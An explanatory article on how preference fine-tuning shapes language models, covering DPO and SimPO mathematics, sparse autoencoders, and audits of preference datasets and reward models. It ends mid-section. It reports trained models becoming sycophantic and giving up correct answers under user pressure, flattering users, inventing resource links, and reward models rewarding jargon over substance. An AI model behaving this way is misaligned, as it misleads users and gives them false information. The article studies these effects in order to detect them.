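# What language models learn from preference-based fine-tuning: the evidence from their internal features

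## What does preference fine-tuning optimise, and how can one look for it inside a model?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one response as better; researchers call it the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Developers use the method for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as helpfulness or tact. The label records which response was preferred but not why. A response chosen for its accuracy may also be longer and more flattering than the rejected one, and contain more bold text, and training can strengthen any of these traits. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers a way to find out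 which traits training strengthened.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to improve these predictions over a very large body of text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses to a prompt. This distribution is called a policy, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x.

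A pretrained model is trained to continue documents, not to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap by training the model on example answers, and training on preference pairs follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a method from earlier work on summarisation to general instructions. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 SFT training prompts, then ranked the model's outputs on another 33,000. The team trained a reward model, a network that outputs a single score, to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the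 model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

More recent pipelines keep the same order of stages but change what each stage contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. All of the datasets and intermediate checkpoints are public, which makes it convenient to compare a model before and after a stage of training. The base model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more with extra mathematics and code, then on long documents. It then goes through SFT, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

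The preference data have changed too. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, nobody compared the two responses. A large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, on the theory that a model learns from the gap in quality between them, regardless of how good either response is by itself. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on data of this kind, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected ones. The "chosen" label then means only that the bigger model wrote the response, so the model being trained may learn any of the differences between a big model's prose and a small model's.

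### The reward and the penalty

Turning comparisons into a score requires an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

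where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding the same number to every score on a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so many reward functions fit the same data equally well.

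In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy π starts from the SFT model, here written π₀, and training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing unusual texts on which the reward model was never trained to be accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

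This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of preference tuning is therefore a reweighted version of the starting policy. With β = 0.1, scoring 0.3 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds relative to it by e³, or about 20. A response with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero whatever its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Actual training only approximates this optimum, because computing Z(x) exactly would require summing over every possible response. The formula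 describes only outputs, so it doesn't specify whether the network reaches the new distribution by reusing existing mechanisms or by building new ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

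The awkward Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can apply to the policy directly:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, only the preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The quantity β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the trained model π is than the reference model π₀ to give response y to prompt x, so anyone with both models can compute it for any response.

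For example, suppose that β = 0.1 and that training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm), making it e² or about 7.4 times as likely as before. Suppose it has also lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 1 nat, making it about 37% as likely as before. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. So a shift of 3 nats, which changed the relative odds of the two responses twentyfold, reduced the loss only modestly. The implicit reward now gives the labelled preference a probability of 57%. A probability of 90% would require a margin of about 2.2, or a shift of 22 nats at this β. A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−margin), which here has fallen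 from 0.5 to 0.43, so the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect.

The loss constrains only the difference. If the chosen response had lost 1 nat while the rejected one lost 4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.55. The chosen response can have a higher implicit reward and still be less probable than the rejected one, because the reference model may have strongly favoured the rejected response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO, the policy gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

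SimPO, their variant, drops the reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, (β/|y|) log π(y | x), where |y| is the length of the response, and it demands that the chosen response win by at least a target margin γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ ).

Suppose β = 2 and γ = 0.5, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 nats for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one. The policy already ranks the pair correctly, by 0.4 after scaling, but this is 0.1 short of the target margin, so the loss is 0.74 and training continues to widen the gap. Dividing by length matters because longer responses have lower total log-probability. Without it, training has to inflate the probability of long chosen responses to rank them above the rejected ones, and Meng and colleagues found that the model then drifts towards longer and worse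 text.

### Three things that people call "the objective"

People use "the objective" of preference tuning to mean the labels, the reward or something inside the policy, and these can differ.

Preference labels reward whatever distinguishes the chosen responses in a dataset from the rejected ones, whether or not anybody intended it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the reward as a sum of terms, one per concept, on the simplifying assumption that the concepts are independent. Helpfulness might contribute one term and safety another. But some terms may belong to properties that merely correlate with the labels, and a single number per response isn't enough to identify them. One can study this objective without training anything, by measuring how the chosen and rejected responses differ.

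The reward model, or the implicit reward after DPO, is a function fitted to those labels. It also scores responses that were never in the dataset, and it may reflect some of the differences between chosen and rejected responses but miss others. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the reward that training extracts differs from what a person would see in the labels. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, yet they found no pair in the preference data in which the chosen response gives way like this. However, the model that wrote many of the chosen responses gives way 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the matching rejected responses. Their explanation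 follows from the algebra above. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. That ratio reflects any habit on which the models differ, including habits that no individual pair shows.

The implicit reward is computed entirely from output probabilities, so it doesn't show what the trained policy's internals respond to in producing them. Two networks could assign the same probabilities to every response in the training set even if one tracks whether an answer is correct and the other tracks whether it looks like a textbook. Their outputs would differ only on new prompts. A policy trained against a separate reward model can also differ internally from that model, because the reward model scores a finished response, whereas the policy has to choose each token before the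 rest of the response exists and so has different cues available.

The sections that follow take these in the same order: the labels, then the reward, then the policy's internals, which need the most apparatus.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along one vector (a list of typically a few thousand numbers) for each token in the text. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Each token's vector therefore works like a shared channel running from the bottom of the stack to the top, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024)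 describes each neuron in an MLP block as having a fixed vector, which is multiplied by how active the neuron is and added to the stream. The numbers that the network computes on a given text are its activations.

Reading activations neuron by neuron often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere only a little, and few concepts are present in any one piece of text, so the interference stays manageable. On this view, a feature is a direction that stands for one concept,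 and it is active to the degree that the activation vector points that way.

Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to learn one. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary of features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from those strengths:

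x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, penalises feature activity. With far more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct x, most of them meaningless blends. The sparsity penalty favours reconstructions that use few features, in the hope that those features will be meaningful. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

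Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Their dictionaries held about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This is impressive, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

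The training uses no concept labels. A person or another language model adds them afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and proposing a description, so a phrase like "the flattery feature" is shorthand for a hypothesis. Researchers also disagree about how well such dictionaries match the units the model computes with.

### Correlation, and tests that intervene

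Suppose that an SAE feature labelled "bulleted lists" fires more on chosen responses than on rejected ones inside a reward model. This is only a correlation, because responses with lists may also be longer and better organised, and the score could depend on either of those rather than on the list feature. To learn whether the feature affects the score, one has to change it, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes.

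One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. "Error in code" is therefore a good description of when the feature is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that this does not show that the feature affects what the model does. To test that, Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to three times its usual maximum while the model was reading a correct program, and the model made up an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on a program with a real bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

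This kind of intervention is called steering. In its simplest form, one adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, x′ = x + α·dᵢ, and runs the later layers on the result. In the best-known example, setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Steering shows that a direction *can* drive behaviour. But such a high setting puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so the result is rather little evidence of how much the feature contributes in normal use.

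Ablation, by contrast, switches something off. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used the SimPO loss to train a small add-on network to turn SAE features up and down inside Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose own weights stayed frozen. They then cancelled every adjustment the add-on made to features related to style, such as list formatting and punctuation. The preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12, which shows that the add-on had been relying on those adjustments to fit the data. Counting how often it made them could not have shown this.

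Setting a value to zero is a crude way to ablate it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, and that replacing a value with its average over many texts is slightly more principled. Ablation can also understate the importance of what it removes, because when certain attention heads are ablated, others make up for roughly 70% of the lost effect.

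Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with a single component's output replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the components that track the language, but not those that handle the landmark. Ablation doesn't offer this choice, because it removes all the information the component carries.

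The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run in which the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. The results can differ, for example when a behaviour needs two components at once. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, but breaking either one stops it.

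For studying preference tuning, it is more useful to patch activations between models than between prompts. Yang and colleagues ran a set of provocative prompts through a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language, and recorded the average activation of particular MLP neurons. They then set the same neurons to those values in the pre-DPO model and measured how much less toxic its continuations became. The share of DPO's total effect on toxicity that the patch reproduces estimates how much of that effect is due to changes in those neurons' activations.

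Activation patching estimates the effect of one part of a model by changing that part while the others stay as they were or adjust in response. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether researchers can reuse that estimate once another part has changed. For example, if patching one attention head moves the output by 0.5, it might not do so after an earlier head has changed. Patching one site at a time generally cannot settle this, because it doesn't test the states in which both have changed independently. The question matters for fine-tuning, which changes a great many parts at once. Researchers can address it by patching both sites together and comparing the results. When Kadu and colleagues did this on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They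 call that result exploratory, and it concerns a single small circuit in a model that never had preference tuning.

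## What do the preference data reward?

Preference datasets can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, so it is hard to tell what the labels reward by reading them. The usual shortcut is to pick a trait, such as length or politeness, and count how often the chosen response has more of it, but this only finds traits that somebody thought to count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate traits.

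They distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair tend to differ, and its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response won. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, for example, no number of labels can show whether annotators like formality.

### From pairs of texts to named traits

The method turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes to represent a text's meaning. It then subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A, and trains an SAE on these differences, separately for each dataset. Each SAE has only 32 features, of which about 4 are active on an average pair. Larger SAEs mostly added redundant features. Feature values can be negative, unlike in a standard SAE. A positive value means that response A shows more of the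 trait the feature represents, and a negative value means that response B does. The features describe the texts, and needn't correspond to anything inside a model later trained on them.

Next, Movva and colleagues use GPT-5 to generate a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs on which the feature is strongly active. A description can fit those five pairs but not others, so they use a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to label which response in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The correlation between these labels and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. They discard any feature whose best description has no statistically significant correlation. A description that passes can still fit the feature only loosely, so they recommend looking at a range of examples before relying on it.

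The last step relates each feature to the labels by logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the method fits α, β and γ to the data. The length term is there because longer responses often win, and traits such as detailed explanation tend to come with length. To make β easier to read, they convert it into a change in win rate: how much likelier response A is to win when it has more of the trait than when B does, at equal length.

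Each regression contains one feature plus length, so a feature's estimated effect can come from another trait that accompanies it. When each dataset's ten strongest features were put into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 features across five datasets remained significant, so outright duplication seems rare. But no regression can adjust for traits that are missing from the dictionary.

A predictor that used only these few nameable features reached an average AUC of 0.672 across the datasets. (AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5.) A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned as a reward model on the same labels, reached 0.766. The features therefore capture about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share ranges from 93% on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on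 pairs of model responses, to 30% on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

These figures cover only open-ended prompts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so correctness can explain fewer of the labels.

Some evidence also suggests that the features match what annotators had in mind. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

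### What seven datasets reward

The analysis covers five datasets besides Arena and HH-RLHF. In PRISM and Community Alignment, recruited annotators held conversations with models about values. In the Reddit data, the chosen response is the comment with more upvotes. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture the Allen Institute for AI assembled to train open models. For each dataset, the table gives Movva and colleagues' estimate of one of the strongest effects in each direction, in percentage points of win rate at equal length.

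| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | direct answers with concrete suggestions (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | withholding harmful or unethical advice (+14) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | an informative answer of several sentences (+44) | answering only "yes" (−32) |
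| Reddit | concise, direct advice (+31) | a brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | a long, reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | coherent, fluent language (+43) | a short, minimal response (−34) |

Preference data fairly consistently reward directness and structured formatting, but whether they reward refusals depends on the dataset. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF annotators preferred the refusals. Training on raw Arena votes therefore rewards compliance with toxic requests, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

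Movva and colleagues compared the same traits across datasets by having a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each one. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, whereas PRISM annotators disliked informality more than any other trait in the comparison. A critical stance that dwells on negative consequences did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment. Developers often train on a mix of such datasets. The standard loss does not account for who labelled each pair, so opposite preferences may cancel out or, as Movva and colleagues warn, influence the model in unexpected ways.

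Annotators within one dataset also disagree. Community Alignment's annotators as a whole penalise prose instead of lists more heavily than any other trait, but an estimated 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

The way a dataset's responses are generated affects which preferences it can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM used responses from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. The responses in Community Alignment came from a single model prompted for diverse values, and its features concern content, such as luxury, tradition or the environment. Collecting more labels on PRISM's existing pairs would reveal little about whether people want eco-friendly travel tips, because the two responses in a pair rarely differ in that way.

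### Preferences as written principles

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), uses written rules instead of numerical features. It shows a language model individual pairs with their labels and asks for rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then clusters the rules, keeps one from each cluster, and tests how often each remaining rule picks the labelled winner. The best rules form a short "constitution", which counts as a good summary of the original labels if a language model that follows it reproduces most of them.

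A language model would reproduce many of the labels in this test without a constitution, because it already shares many ordinary preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore also ran the test on a dataset with every label flipped. The default judge agreed with 34% of the flipped labels, and a judge with a constitution agreed with 61%, so the rules carry information about the dataset.

The two methods agree on at least one of the conflicts between datasets. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that favours neutrality over providing information. Where the rule was relevant, it correctly predicted the preferred response in 58% of PRISM pairs but 41% of Arena pairs.

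Movva and colleagues compared the methods using the top ten features or rules for each of five datasets. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 written rules. The rules for Arena mentioned neither refusals nor Markdown. The limit of ten rules may partly explain this, because in a larger run with 400 candidate rules, Findeis and colleagues found one favouring numbered lists, which picked the winner in 62% of the Arena pairs it applied to. When both features and rules were included in the same regression, 21 of the rules were still significant, so they capture some things that the 32-feature dictionaries miss. However, the rules are harder to treat as *the* explanation, because quite different constitutions can reproduce the labels equally well.

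### Reading the data through the model's own features

Bhalla and colleagues look inside the model that will train on the data, which neither of these methods does. They start from the fact that the ideal result of preference tuning is a reweighted version of the starting policy. If this roughly holds in practice, it is reasonable to use the concepts that the SFT model already represents to predict what will change. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, then ran it over Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs from Olmo 3's preference optimisation stage.

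In about half of Dolci's pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

Features in such a large dictionary are often too narrow to be useful on their own. One might fire on bold text in Markdown and another on bold text in LaTeX. Bhalla and colleagues therefore work with clusters of features that tend to be active together. They use these clusters to search the dataset in two ways.

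The feature-conditioned view starts from a concept in the responses and shows where in the dataset the labels favour it. It first sorts the pairs into 512 topic groups, using the features that are active in either response. The sorting ignores which response won, because grouping pairs by how the chosen response differs from the rejected one would guarantee finding such a difference within a group.

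Each pair then gets a chosen-minus-rejected score for each feature cluster. A feature counts as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. It contributes +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the cluster. Suppose that a cluster has 10 features, of which 6 are present only in the chosen response, 1 only in the rejected response and 3 in both. The score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The final statistic compares topic groups:

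Δ = (average score inside the group) − (average score outside it).

Comparing each group with the rest of the dataset removes differences unrelated to the topic. For example, if chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, more features will pass the threshold on the chosen side in every group. By default, the tool lists only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

The prompt-conditioned view starts from what the user asked. It finds clusters of features that are active on similar prompts, such as requests for taboo fiction, and takes the pairs whose prompts express a cluster most strongly. It then checks whether the chosen responses in those pairs differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. An audit might find more refusals among chosen responses than among rejected ones. That is good if the prompts were dangerous but bad if they were harmless requests for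 advice, so the finding can't be judged without the prompts. Movva and colleagues gave their SAE only the responses, because adding the prompt did not improve its predictions.

### Forecasts tested by training

Bhalla and colleagues then checked their forecasts, a step that few audits of preference data include. They sampled the Llama model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after training it on Dolci with DPO, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. For the feature-conditioned view, the forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in these changes between clusters (R² = 0.9). For the prompt-conditioned view, R² was 0.58.

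They think the second figure is lower because many prompt clusters are rare. A typical one covers around 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model's behaviour noticeably. This is a problem for auditing because the method's forecasts are least accurate for the behaviours a developer is most likely to overlook.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the prompts came from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts hold for other kinds of conversation. The same SAE also produced both the forecast and the measurement, so any change from training that the SAE doesn't represent would be missing from both and wouldn't lower the score.

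The checks that don't depend on the SAE are therefore valuable. The feature-conditioned view showed many pairs in Dolci whose chosen response complies with an unsafe request. On standard safety benchmarks, the model indeed refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so DPO seems to have made it less inclined to refuse in general. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same drop in refusals of harmful requests in other models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

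The prompt-conditioned view turned up narrower problems, and four of them grew after DPO:

- On speculative physics questions, the model flattered the user more and went along with the user's framing instead of correcting it. A GPT-5.5 judge rated this on a scale from 1 to 7.
- The model wrote more fan fiction with questionable content.
- Given a question from a well-known benchmark, it was more often able to name the benchmark, which makes its benchmark scores harder to trust.
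- On sensitive topics it added more links to resources, and nearly all of the links were made up.

Bhalla and colleagues picked these as some of the most interesting and egregious cases. The cases show that the method can find real problems, but its hit rate is unknown because there is no count of predicted behaviours that failed to appear.

### From a correlation in the data to a habit in the model

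All of these methods find correlations, so a trait that predicts the labels may not be the reason people chose a response. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that these responses lost because they brought up sustainability when nobody had asked. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning.

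A model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the choice, as Movva and colleagues point out. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant. The cause of the choices matters more for deciding what to do about this. If users objected to sustainability only because it was irrelevant, a developer should add pairs in which it is on topic rather than conclude that users dislike the subject.

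It is harder to predict how *strongly* a model will pick up a correlate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. They had a language model rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one trait, such as length or jargon, and compared the reward models' choices with those of human judges. In a sample of the training data, a response with jargon was preferred over one without it only 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models chose differently from the human majority on more than half of the pairs that differed mainly in jargon, usually by preferring the version with jargon. Averaged over five traits, the presence of a trait correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the human judges' choices.

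A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the model, but this doesn't happen with every trait. Labellers preferred the structured response in 65.5% of the training pairs in which only one response was structured, and the reward models favored structure about as much as the human judges did. The judges weren't the people who labelled the training data, so some of the gap between the models and the judges on other traits may also reflect disagreement between the judges and the labellers.

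Some labels, however, have hardly any effect. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 3,873 confirmed flawed records in HH-RLHF, found by searching for pairs whose labels contradict those of similar pairs. During DPO training, the loss on these records rose well above log 2, its value before training, whereas it would have fallen if DPO could memorise the labels. The trained model ranked most of these pairs the opposite way to their labels because it had learned the convention that the similar pairs followed. Filters that assess one pair at a time missed over 99% of these records.

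The hardest cases are habits that don't appear in any of the preference pairs, such as the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found after DPO on Dolci. The pairs still caused the sycophancy. A model trained on only the pairs written by the two Qwen models gave in 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the SFT model. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the same pairs, the rate was 0.6%.

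Bhalla and colleagues had also looked for sycophancy in Dolci but found little outside the physics cluster, and DPO barely changed their model's scores on general sycophancy tests. Their results may differ from Blank and colleagues' because the tests were different. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and a model can do this more often without scoring much differently on broader tests. The choice of starting model probably doesn't explain the difference, because Blank and colleagues also saw the rate more than double when they trained a Llama-based model on Dolci.

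If the signal were concentrated in certain pairs, one could find them and take them out. Blank and colleagues used a method that had traced other unwanted behaviours to particular training examples, and removed up to 60,000 pairs with it. Sycophancy hardly fell. They also tried the reverse, selecting the pairs that should transmit the most sycophancy. The selection method, logit-linear selection, gives each pair the score

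w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)],

where p is a model's probability for a response and s is an instruction that describes the trait. The score is high when the instruction makes the model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. On Dolci's Qwen pairs, training on the selected subset produced little more sycophancy than training on a random one.

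The same selection method does work on other data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model scored 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, an ordinary preference dataset. Compared with DPO on a random subset, DPO on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs increased sycophancy or malicious behaviour, depending on the instruction, even when the trained model was unrelated to the scoring model. The paper's own method, SALVE, could use such subsets to recover prompts that reflect the hidden trait, so auditors need not spot the trait in any single pair.

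For Dolci, the most useful information was which models had written the responses. Blank and colleagues regenerated the data with different pairs of teacher models, one writing the chosen responses and the other the rejected ones, and trained 15 new models on the results. They then divided the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen responses by that of the other teacher. The logarithm of this ratio predicted the trained model's sycophancy with an R² of 0.76. Calculating it requires testing the two teachers but not reading any of the response pairs.

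## What do reward models respond to internally?

A reward model can exaggerate some of the traits that its training labels favour and ignore others, so finding out what it rewards means looking at the model itself. This is easier than with a chatbot, because the output is a single number and the last step of the calculation is simple. The network reads the prompt and the response, and its last layer produces an activation vector h at the final token. The reward head then computes

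r = w · h + b,

where w is a learned vector of the same length as h, and b is a constant. Whatever the network has computed about the response can affect the score only by moving h along the direction w.

### A score as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a constant vector plus a few features, each with a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. Putting this into the formula gives

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + … + constant.

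*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, calls w · dᵢ the feature's reward alignment. This is the reward that each unit of the feature adds, and it can be calculated from the weights without running the model.

As a toy example, suppose that an SAE has three features and that a reward model scores two responses, A and B.

| Feature | Reward alignment | Strength in A | Strength in B | Contribution to B's lead |
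|---|---|---|---|---|
| explains the steps | +0.5 | 4 | 2 | −1.0 |
| thanks the user | +0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| contains a web address | −1.2 | 1 | 0 | +1.2 |

B scores 1.4 higher than A, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into an 80% chance that a labeller prefers B. The breakdown shows that B scores higher because it thanks the user and contains no web address, even though it explains less. The constants are the same for both responses, so they cancel.

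In practice the SAE misses some part e of h, which contributes w · e to the score. Nothing in ordinary SAE training keeps that contribution small, so an SAE could capture 95% of the variance in h and still miss most of the difference between two scores. *IR³* (2026) therefore adds a term to the SAE's training loss that penalises errors along w.

The formula also applies only to an SAE trained on the final vector. A feature in an earlier layer affects the score through all the later layers, so researchers have to change the feature and measure how the score changes.

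### Features in an early preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model was built on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, and trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They then looked at the 2,000 response pairs with the largest gaps in reward.

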